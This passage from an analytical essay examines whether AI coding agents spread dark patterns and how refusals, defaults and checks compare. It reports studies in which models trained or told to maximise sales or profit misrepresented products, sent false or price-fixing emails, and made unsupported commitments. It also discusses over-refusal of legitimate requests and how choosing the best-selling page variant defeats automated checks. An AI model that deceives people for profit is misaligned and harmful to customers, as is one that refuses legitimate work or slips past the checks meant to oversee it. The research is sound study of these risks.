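### What changes in the uplift formula

If the agent leaves the box unticked, no programmer will tick it later, so P_plain, the probability that a dark pattern reaches end users despite a better default, may be close to zero. In the earlier example of a professional who wanted a dark pattern, the probability that it reached end users after a refusal was still 0.94.

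The dark pattern may also be unintended, which matters because an owner who never thought of a pre-ticked box has no reason to reword the request or look for a plugin if the agent leaves it out. The business is still responsible for its checkout page, but the threat of a fine can only deter an owner who knows what is on the page.

The third change is that another interface costs almost nothing. Owners who could never have paid a web agency can now have a shop, and an agent can write 20 versions of a page where a designer might have drawn two. The formula for one page then has to be multiplied by the number of sites, N:

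U_total = N × (P_dark − P_plain) × H

Each shop may do little harm, but N can be very large, and one change to the agent's default affects all of them.

Refusing to write a requested dark pattern may make less difference when the request comes from another agent. That agent can reword a refused request within seconds, as many times as it takes, whereas a person might have given up. Agents therefore strengthen the case for good defaults more clearly than the case for refusals.

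### How much code do agents write?

Most of the figures come from public software projects, because researchers can inspect their history. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 code repositories, which estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, in the projects it followed, commits (saved changes to the code) carrying an AI agent's signature rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The real share is probably higher, since developers can save an agent's code under their own names.

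Agents were writing a small but fast-growing part of public code in early 2026. Few of the public projects written with agents are online shops, and an owner who builds a shop with an agent has little reason to publish the code.

### How much of it does a person read?

In a shared project, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before someone merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the reviewed pull requests, 58.8% were reviewed only by other AI tools, so about 16% of the total had any recorded human review.

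Recorded human review is about as rare for people's code. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's had a recorded human review. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since the person who merged it may have looked first. But these percentages also overstate how much careful review took place, because they include remarks as brief as "thanks", and 28% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool.

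Human review of agents' code also seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests. The share of agents' work merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for people's work. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human-written code was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

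Popular projects may be stricter still. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests that agents had submitted to repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 1,249 (11%) had no human comment.

The coffee shop has none of this. Its owner works alone, and the agent puts its changes straight online. Surveys of "vibe coding" (building software by prompting and judging it mainly by whether it runs) are a better guide to such owners. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026, *From Prompting to Verification*) surveyed 162 people who work this way, a third of whom had no programming background. The only people who reported never checking AI-written code before using it were in that third. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked. All the groups were about equally aware that such code can be flawed, so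 they differed more in what they could do about it.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review of 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources, found much the same habits. Many people skipped testing, used the code exactly as it came, or asked the AI to check its own work. Sources like these overrepresent people with a story to tell. But a person who judges a page by whether it runs will not catch a pre-ticked box, because the page runs just as well with one.

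### Does rewarding sales produce deception?

In the coffee shop, the ticked box came from habit, but the tests on visitors could also favour dark patterns without anybody asking for them. The best-known experiment on this kind of pressure is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to sell electronics:

1. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, based on its Amazon description.
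2. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose between the pitches.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained model wrote pitches for 1,024 other products, and GPT-4o flagged any that misrepresented the description.

The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. In the results below, the sales gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

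| Model and training | Sales gain (percentage points) | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description mentioned no such material.

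The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Even that increase is uncertain, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but its sales barely rose, so customers can't have been rewarding the deception.

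The evidence is stronger in a repeat of the experiment that described customers by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% under the second training method, with an increase in all three runs. Across both kinds of customer, misrepresentation increased in all eight comparisons. The sales gains also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training for sales therefore seems to increase deception, but only slightly in these models.

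Later studies used newer models or different kinds of pressure. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simulation in which 13 advanced models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The models were told to make a profit, and their instructions didn't mention honesty. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims, which the researchers could check against the simulator's records, were the most common. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times higher when the sender was short of stock. The more successful models were no more honest than the rest. But the emails went to rival businesses, and the models might treat customers differently.

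*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents and warns that training agents to maximise financial gain is risky. An instruction alone can have a similar effect. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), a model told to sell offered customers a next step more often, but it also made commitments that the facts it had did not support. The coffee shop is closer to this second case, because its owner trains nothing and only asks for more subscribers.

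### What tests on visitors are likely to reward

These experiments concern sales pitches, emails and conversations, and none of them let an agent test web pages on real visitors. The likely outcome of such testing depends partly on statistics, because the agent would select designs whose effects are large enough to detect.

The earlier calculation showed that a test needs thousands of visitors per version to detect a modest improvement from an honest design change, more than many small shops can manage. By the same calculation, a test needs only about 110 visitors per version to detect a difference as large as the one that mild dark patterns made in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. A small shop may therefore find out within days that a page with dark patterns outperforms two honest pages, even if it can't tell which of the honest pages is better.

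That makes testing by agents more worrying on small sites than testing by people was. Small businesses rarely had anyone to write the versions or run the comparison, but an agent can do both. It can also select a dark pattern without intending to deceive. If one of its 20 versions happens to make declining harder, that version will win the comparison because it sells more.

### A planned audit

Lin's research plan would fill part of this gap. It calls for 600 designs, made in response to neutral, sales-oriented and creative requests as well as the openly manipulative one described earlier. Software would first look for warning signs such as faint text, a "Decline" button smaller than "Accept", or phrases like "offer expires". People would then confirm each suspected dark pattern. The paper mentions "our findings" but contains no data, so it is not evidence of how often these tools produce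 dark patterns.

The plan could make the tools look better than they are, because people would check only the designs that the software flags, and any dark pattern it misses would count as clean. The audit would also end with the finished design, before an agent tests different versions on visitors.

### Do companies still require sign-off?

One objection is that serious companies don't let agents publish unread code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) argues that experienced developers supervise agents closely, and cites a study in which 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-generated code. The trend that Agarwal and colleagues found also supports this objection. When a company does review an agent's pages, the agent is in much the same position as an ordinary coding assistant, so the triviality argument applies again to any dark pattern the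 company wants.

But reviewers mostly look for code that is broken or insecure, and a pre-ticked box is neither. It may also be a single word in a change that runs to thousands of lines. People who look at the finished page can miss dark patterns too, as most of the people who built the shoe shop did. Reviewers work for the business, which wants more subscribers. Sign-off probably protects the company from faulty software better than it protects end users from dark patterns.

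### Can automated checks replace the reviewer?

Software can cheaply inspect every page an agent writes. Researchers have tried three approaches, with fairly good results on the dark patterns that are easiest to see.

Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, made 26 web pages and page elements, 22 of them manipulative, and asked GPT-4o to make each one less manipulative several times in a row. With a one-sentence instruction, three rounds removed the manipulation completely in 45% of cases and broke the page in 16%. Adding twelve rules raised complete removal to 72%, with partial removal in another 19%. In 3% of cases the model still broke the page, invented facts or changed essential information. It sometimes added a promise that customers could cancel at any time, which would be a new deception if false. More rounds did not help, and whole pages got much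 worse. The researchers left out obstruction, sneaking and forced action because rewriting a page often can't fix them, as when a company accepts cancellations only by phone.

An AI agent can look for dark patterns by using a site as a customer would. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested an agent running GPT-5 on 456 websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agent followed the steps for requesting one's own data, a right under California law, and reported any dark patterns. It completed the process on 87 of the 100 sites that people had also examined. On those 87, it found 74.4% of the dark patterns, and 88% of its reports were correct. It was good at spotting unnecessary steps but found only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information.

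On the remaining sites it completed 79% of the processes. Crashes and anti-bot security caused about half of its failures, a problem that an agent checking its own shop could largely avoid. Sun and colleagues still recommend human oversight for such audits, though human judgment is also imperfect, as the two annotators agreed only moderately until they had discussed their first 20 sites.

Mehta and colleagues used their collection of deliberately flawed pages to train a model small enough to check every page with little computing power. Training raised its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most flaws and raises few false alarms, from 36% to 84% across all 19 types of flaw. The model scored 100% on trick questions and 97% on both hidden costs and guilt-tripping links, but only 55% on misdirection, such as a bright "Subscribe" button beside a faint "No thanks". AI models often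 add misdirection to the pages they build. The test pages were artificial, and another AI model supplied the correct answers, which no person checked, so the detector could perform worse on real shops.

None of these systems can tell from the page alone whether "Only 3 left" is true. The agent that built the shop often can, because it has access to the stock records, and it could refuse to display a number that doesn't come from them. An ordinary assistant that sees only the developer's request cannot do this.

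### Choosing the winner can defeat the check

An automated check that misses some dark patterns becomes less reliable when an agent tests many versions of a page and keeps the one that sells best. Suppose ten of the agent's 20 sign-up pages contain a dark pattern, and the check has a 74% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.74^10, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, at least one page with a dark pattern reaches the sales test, where it will probably win.

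Firm rules are harder to evade than a general judgement about whether a page seems deceptive. Lin proposes "Ethical Unit Tests", automatic tests that a page must pass before launch. One could count the clicks needed to join and to cancel, and block the launch if cancelling takes more. Another could reject any pre-ticked optional box. These rules cover only the tricks someone anticipated, but their results don't depend on how a model interprets the page.

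The agent's goal can change too. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* proposes that a sales agent should maximise genuine progress towards a suitable purchase, minus a penalty for misrepresentation. The agent would also have to meet minimum standards for product fit and factual support, and stay below a limit on harm to consumers. Under this goal, a coffee shop subscription that the customer cancels at the first charge might count against the page that sold it. Nobody has shown that the proposal works on real shops.

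The owner has little reason to install these safeguards, since a check that removes dark patterns may also reduce sales. The company that supplies the agent is in a better position to build them in.

### Ten thousand shops

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 owners each have an agent build a shop, 1,000 people see each sign-up page, and half the pages contain a dark pattern. If the dark patterns work as well as the mild ones in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, the harm per affected shop is about $6,200, as in the earlier example of the novice.

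| Safeguard | Shops with a dark pattern | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | $31.0 million |
| Owners check and remove a fifth | 4,000 | $24.8 million |
| Better default, 35% instead of 50% | 3,500 | $21.7 million |
| Automated check that catches 74% | 1,300 | $8.1 million |
| Better default and automated check | 910 | $5.6 million |

The share of dark patterns that owners remove, one fifth, matches the four people in 20 who raised a concern about the shoe shop. The figure for the better default is based on about the same improvement that Chen and colleagues saw with their best instruction, though that improvement could have been due to chance. If every dark pattern were only a bright button with a tenth of the effect, each figure in the last column would fall by nine-tenths. If the agents test many versions on visitors, the automated check will work less well than it does in the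 table.

The better default alone keeps dark patterns off 1,500 shops. If each refusal lowered the probability of deployment by 0.20, as it did for the novice, 7,500 of the 10,000 owners would have to ask for dark patterns outright for refusals to have the same effect.

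## Is "someone else would write it" a good reason to help?

Some owners ask outright for dark patterns. Even if the triviality argument is right about these cases, and a developer who is refused gets the same page from another assistant within minutes, that doesn't automatically mean the first assistant should have written it. People have given the same excuse for selling arms, and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1970s.

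### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will otherwise do the work.

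If "someone else would do it" is a good defence, it excuses almost any wrong, including contract killing, since someone will always take the job. Most people reject the excuse in such cases, but consequentialists, who judge acts mainly by their consequences, have difficulty refuting it. Glover, who defends a consequentialist approach, replies that acts with no effect at all are rarer than they seem.

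Part of the confusion comes from treating a tiny difference as no difference. People who don't give to famine relief because the famine will continue anyway overlook the person their money could have saved. It is easy to make the same mistake about dark patterns. Regulators found possible dark patterns on most of the sites they examined, so one more site that makes it hard to cancel a subscription hardly changes the total, but the subscribers stuck there lose the same money however many other sites do this.

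The scientist's claim is different, because the weapons get made either way. Glover responds by looking for side effects, since other things may go better if the scientist refuses, even if the weapons are the same.

### What else does a refusal change?

Imagine a programmer at a web agency whose boss asks for the five-screen cancellation page. A colleague will build it if the programmer says no. Glover's side effects apply fairly well here:

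- The programmer can spend the time on something more useful, while the colleague might not have looked for anything better to do.
- A refusal on principle may make such work slightly less respectable among people who know the programmer.
- The programmer can criticise dark patterns without looking like a hypocrite.
- Someone who takes the work but secretly does it badly may find that the habit of bad faith spreads to the rest of their life.

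Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting, and so might a junior programmer who would be fired for refusing.

Most of these effects are weaker for an AI assistant. Refusing one request doesn't free a model for better work, since it can answer thousands of others at the same time. Colleagues also don't see the refusal, because it happens in a private conversation, though an AI company can publish the rule behind it.

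Training may have a similar effect on a model's character. Anthropic believes that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. If so, training a model to write fake countdowns on request might make it more likely to deceive in other situations. But training it to refuse too much could also do damage. In Anthropic's example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, could learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for dark patterns.

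So for a single request, "someone else would write it" is a better excuse for an assistant than for a programmer.

### George the chemist

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams described a case in which refusing a job makes things worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has small children, and his family is under strain. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will advance the research faster.

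Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism in which the goal is the greatest total well-being, George should take the job because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this is right. In his view, people have a special responsibility for what they do, as opposed to what others do. He thought it was an attack on George's integrity to ask him to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation.

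A programmer who has spent years campaigning for honest design could refuse to write the cancellation page for the same reason, even if a less scrupulous colleague would write it and add a fake countdown. The reason applies even if refusing doesn't help subscribers. It is weaker than George's, because he would spend years working on weapons that kill people, while the programmer would spend an afternoon on a page that costs subscribers money.

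Glover is sceptical of Williams's argument, because a person who refuses may avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result. He discusses another of Williams's cases, in which a traveller arrives as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the rest go free. If the traveller refuses for the sake of their integrity, nineteen more people die. Glover says we might admire a person who can't bring themselves to shoot and still think they made the wrong decision.

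This objection is much weaker against an assistant that refuses to write a dark pattern. If the developer gets an identical page elsewhere, the refusal leaves subscribers no worse off, and the developer spends perhaps ten extra minutes on the work. The objection becomes strong again only if the developer ends up with something worse, such as a plugin that also generates fake orders.

George's convictions are part of a life he has built, and it is unsettled whether a language model has any comparable integrity to protect. The people who train the model do have convictions, though, and some of them may not want to build a tool that helps trap subscribers, even if a competitor already sells one.

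Williams's argument also shows a gap in the triviality argument. If someone else would write the page anyway, that removes one reason to refuse, but it doesn't supply a reason to help. The reason to help has to be the time the developer saves. Saving that time is plainly a benefit when the developer wants an honest timer. If the developer wants to trap people, a strict consequentialist still counts the ten minutes as a benefit, while others would say that making a deception more convenient is worth nothing. I expect most people would give the saved time little weight in that case.

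### One model answers everyone

A programmer who refuses affects one page, but a model's refusals work as a policy, as Anthropic points out.

Glover considers whether people should ask "What if everyone did this?" instead of "What if I do this?" The philosopher David Lyons had objected that the two questions are equivalent once the act is fully described. "What if every scientist worked on chemical weapons?" sounds alarming, but if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, the answer is again that nothing changes. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is only a thought experiment for a programmer, but it partly describes a model's actual situation, because everyone who asks that model gets a similar answer, though its policy doesn't cover rival models.

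Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a year for dark patterns, each for a page that would do $6,200 of harm, and that a refusal lowers the probability of deployment by only 0.001:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $6,200 = $6.2 million

In this example, the policy of refusing keeps 1,000 dark patterns offline, even though 999 of every 1,000 refusals achieve nothing. Anyone who looked at only a few refusals would wrongly conclude that refusing is pointless.

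But the costs grow at the same rate. If each refusal wastes $15 of a developer's time, a million refusals waste $15 million, more than the harm they prevent. Refusing breaks even when it lowers the probability by about 0.0024 ($15 ÷ $6,200), whether the assistant receives one request or a million. A large number of requests is still a reason not to round a small effect down to zero.

If the effect of each refusal is exactly zero, a million refusals also prevent nothing. A company would find it hard to prove that the effect is zero, but it only needs to show that the effect is below the break-even point. It could be 95% confident of that if it followed 1,250 developers whom the assistant had refused and who would otherwise have deployed the page, and all of them deployed it anyway.

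### Beans, chickens and thresholds

In a well-known example from Glover, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but every bowl ends up empty. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act is responsible for a hundredth of it.

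The same reasoning applies to needless screens that each waste only a few seconds of a subscriber's time. It doesn't answer the scientist, though. Each bandit does take a hundred beans, but if one stayed home and a substitute took the same beans, the villagers would be just as hungry.

Other harms happen only when the number of acts reaches a threshold. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know whether their purchase will trigger an order should expect an average effect of 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. An act that probably changes nothing can therefore still have a substantial expected effect.

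Mark Budolfson (2019), in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism*, replies that the expected effect of one purchase can be much smaller than the average effect, because supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, for example, so one fewer purchase may only mean a little more waste. Customers who know this have good reason to think that their own purchase is very unlikely to change how much meat is produced.

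Both arguments apply to refusals. Suppose a developer tries up to five assistants and gives up only if all five refuse. One assistant's refusal then matters only when the other four also refuse. If each of them refuses half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and refusing a million requests would stop 62,500 pages. If each refuses 1% of the time, the chance is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, and a million refusals would probably not stop a single page.

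The second case is an extreme form of Budolfson's point. The slack is the supply of other assistants willing to write the code, and a company that knows about it can't assume that its refusals have an average effect. But the slack shrinks whenever another company starts to refuse, so the value of one company's refusals depends on what the others do.

Glover calls effects that build on themselves "spirals". For example, a small party that wins more votes looks more electable, and so wins more votes next time. Refusals could spread similarly if companies copied each other, but there is no evidence that this is happening. Glover also warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins.

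Fairness may matter too. If four companies refuse and a fifth helps, the fifth fails to contribute, makes the others' refusals useless and may win their customers. Glover accepts a complaint of unfairness against someone who stops pushing a car and leaves the others to push harder, but not against someone who skips a vote that their side will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's essay, points out that people who care about fairness may object even when nobody else has to work harder. The fifth company seems to be in the wrong on either view.

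### How Anthropic weighs replaceability

The absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's constitution cover things like weapons capable of mass casualties, so a dark pattern is a matter for judgement. Counterfactual impact is one of eight factors in that judgement, which apply to the five-screen cancellation page roughly as follows:

| Factor | The cancellation page |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | High, since the page exists to stop people from cancelling |
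| Counterfactual impact | Very low for a professional, perhaps higher for a novice |
| Severity and reversibility | Modest for each person, and refunds are possible but uncommon |
| Breadth | Every subscriber who tries to leave |
| Proximate cause | The developer, who decides to deploy the page |
| Consent | Subscribers have not agreed to it |
| Responsibility | Greater if the developer states the purpose openly, less if the developer lies about it |
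| Vulnerability | Unknown, but some subscribers will be easier to trap than others |

Anthropic assigns no weights to these factors, so the table doesn't determine whether the assistant should help. It does show that "someone else would write it" isn't enough to decide the question by itself.

The comparison with a contractor who respects safety codes is stricter, because a builder can't defend leaving out a fire door by saying another builder would have done the same. But building codes specify what a builder must do, and an assistant has no comparable code for how many screens a cancellation process may have.

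In Claude's constitution, Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, but the rule covers only what Claude sincerely asserts. If Claude writes "Only 3 left" for a shop's page, the shop is making the claim, so whether Claude should help is a question of avoiding harm. Counterfactual impact counts in that decision, whereas under the honesty rule it would be irrelevant that another assistant would write the same sentence.

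By default, Claude must not manipulate the users it talks to with false urgency, or help break consumer protection laws against them, even if the business deploying it wants it to. So a shop's sales chatbot running on Claude shouldn't tell a customer that an offer ends in ten minutes if it doesn't. Oddly, the customer has no such guarantee if the same shop asks Claude to write a page with the same false message, because the customer isn't part of that conversation.

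Anthropic's advice to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message shows why wording matters. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and Claude can tell them what not to mix. If they ask for detailed instructions for making the gas, Claude should be more hesitant, even though the information is available elsewhere, because providing it without hesitation "isn't in line with its character". This reason is closer to Williams's view than to a calculation of consequences.

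Of 1,000 people who ask for a countdown timer, many have a real deadline, but very few who ask for a page that is "as hard as possible to cancel" have an honest use for it. Anthropic also says that some tasks are acceptable even if most people who request them mean harm, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. A plain timer might qualify, but the cancellation page probably wouldn't, because so few honest requesters would benefit.

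Anthropic uses a replaceability argument to justify its existence. It regards AI as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for companies focused on safety to be among the leaders. George's colleague gave him a similar reason to take the job. The argument depends on doing the work more safely than the replacement would, and an assistant can't claim to do that if it writes exactly the dark pattern the developer asked for.

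### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company published a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what OpenAI and developers allow.

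This ranking is the "chain of command". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow instructions from developers and users unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it. The highest, or "root", rules mostly forbid things such as contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, with more emphasis on illegality and privacy at the root level. thezvi also contrasted OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

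Under the chain of command, an assistant would write the cancellation page unless a higher rule prohibits it, and two might. The first is the rule against breaking the law, but the developer would be the one breaking consumer law by deploying the page, and the assistant often can't tell which country's law applies. The second is OpenAI's commitment not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or to undermine human autonomy. A cancellation trap manipulates people at scale, but OpenAI lists this commitment beside its rules on weapons and mass surveillance, and may have meant something much more serious.

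OpenAI justified allowing developers so much freedom by saying that those who impose overly restrictive rules on end users should do worse in a competitive market. That reason is weaker for dark patterns. A cancellation trap makes money by stopping unhappy customers from going to a competitor, and a hidden fee works because customers don't see it when they compare prices.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in the new version that comes closer to dark patterns. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed. So it may not lie to an outsider on a user's behalf, even for a small sum. But in this example the model itself would tell the lie, and it is less clear whether the model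 may write a false message for a developer to publish. A coding agent that writes a false "Only 3 left" and puts the page online itself seems closer to the airline case.

### The cancellation page under both sets of rules

Neither company appears to have published a ruling on cancellation pages. The table gives a reasonable reading of how their principles apply to four versions of the page.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
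|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for one honest discount offer and a clear cancel button | Help | Help |
| The developer asks for five screens and a small grey link, and gives no reason | Unclear | Unclear |
| The developer asks for a page that illegally prevents people from cancelling | Probably refuse | Probably refuse |
| The developer asks only for a cancellation page, and the assistant thinks of adding the screens | Leave them out | Leave them out |

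Anthropic and OpenAI reach the last answer for different reasons. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard when nobody asked for the harmful part. OpenAI wants its models to follow people's intentions, and this developer didn't intend to trap users.

The second row is the difficult one. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive code or help people who are trying to deceive others. For conduct that is legal but moderately harmful to third parties, it only asks Claude to take care. A grey link that subscribers overlook is arguably deceptive, while five clearly labelled screens are tedious but hide nothing. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification, and to give businesses the benefit of the doubt when an instruction plausibly has a legitimate purpose. Keeping customers is a legitimate purpose, but it may not be legitimate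 to do it by wearing them out.

For OpenAI, much depends on whether the page is illegal. US law requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, but doesn't specify how many screens are too many.

The companies' usage policies, which customers have to accept, leave a similar gap. Both prohibit fraud and scams. A page that falsely claims to cancel a subscription would presumably count as fraud, but it is much less clear that five screens of discount offers would.

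These documents also describe what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude might not always live up to the document, and CNA reports that OpenAI admitted something similar about the new Model Spec. A developer who asks for the five screens could therefore get different answers from two models, or from the same model on different days.

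## What does refusal cost developers, and would a warning or an honest alternative do better?

According to the triviality argument, refusals achieve little and also burden developers. Losing ten minutes matters little if the developer wanted to trap subscribers, but more if the request was legitimate. The burden therefore depends mainly on how often an assistant refuses honest developers and what it could have done for them instead.

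### Legitimate requests that look deceptive

| Request | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| A countdown above the "Buy" button | The sale ends when the clock reaches zero |
| "Only 3 left" beside a product | The number comes from the shop's stock records |
| A discount offer on the cancellation page | A visible cancel button sits beside the offer |
| A cookie banner with no reject button | A lecturer shows it to design students |
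| A checkout with a hidden fee | Researchers test whether shoppers or AI agents notice it |

The countdown, the stock message and the discount offer can be honest or deceptive, depending on facts about the shop or the rest of the page. The lecturer and the researchers do want a deceptive page, but nobody loses money on it.

Much of what is known about dark patterns comes from pages that researchers built. For each of the 123 dark patterns in *SusBench*, Guo and colleagues chose a page on a real website and a suitable trick, then gave a language model a simplified copy of the page's code and a description of the trick. A researcher then checked and revised the model's draft. Working code could take minutes, but a convincing dark pattern took about half an hour. A university ethics board approved the study, and the researchers explained the tricks to participants afterwards. But without that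 context, a request to add a misleading button to eBay's product page could just as well come from a fraudster.

The prompts that Mehta and colleagues used to train their detector look even more suspicious. The one for confirmshaming lists guilt-tripping phrases, tells the model to make the result look like real marketing, and forbids code comments that would reveal the trick. A dishonest shop owner would want all of this too. The only innocent explanation is the opening line, which describes the job as an exam page "for students studying dark patterns". The researchers actually used the pages to train and test the detector, which was a legitimate purpose but not the one they stated. An assistant may therefore not learn much even from an honest developer's explanation.

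### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 requests for web pages are deceptive, and that an assistant refuses 90% of those and 5% of the rest:

- Correct refusals: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Mistaken refusals: 980 × 0.05 = 49

The assistant handles 95% of legitimate requests correctly, yet 49 of its 67 refusals (73%) are mistakes. Legitimate requests so outnumber deceptive ones that wrongly refusing a small share of them produces more refusals than correctly refusing most of the deceptive ones.

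A smaller share of refusals would be mistakes if deceptive requests were more common. About 40% of the countdown timers that Mathur and colleagues found in live shops were deceptive. If 1,000 requests for timers had the same mix, an equally accurate assistant would refuse 360 deceptive requests and 30 legitimate ones, so 8% of its refusals would be mistakes. But it probably couldn't stay that accurate, because a request for a fake timer can read exactly like a request for a real one.

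### How often do current models over-refuse?

In most tests, recent models refuse well below 5% of harmless prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of a large set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects when it ran without extra instructions, and 0.34% of them in Anthropic's chat app. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% without extra instructions and 1.54% in the app. The prompts were single messages on many subjects, not coding jobs.

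Anthropic (2026) gave its models, working as coding agents, 61 security requests that its rules allow, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and 61 that the rules prohibit, such as writing malware. Each model received each request ten times. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests and refused 84.3% of the prohibited ones. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, helped with 88.7% and refused 66.6%.

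The table applies these rates to the 1,000 requests in the example and counts every permitted request that the model did not help with as a refusal.

| Rates used | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 111 | 89% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 11 | 39% |

For web design, the real number of mistakes would probably be lower. Anthropic chose permitted requests that resemble prohibited ones, whereas most of the 980 legitimate requests would be for ordinary pages. Models almost never refuse ordinary programming tasks. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses from 17 models.

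Haiku 5.5 improved on both measures, but this doesn't always happen. On similar coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. An AI company that trains a model to refuse dark patterns would therefore also need to test it on honest countdowns. Test sets for over-refusal in coding exist, such as the sets of 750 and 589 harmless prompts used in *PurpCode* (2025), but that work is about cybersecurity. None of these sources gives an over-refusal rate for requests that resemble dark patterns.

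### Who gets turned away

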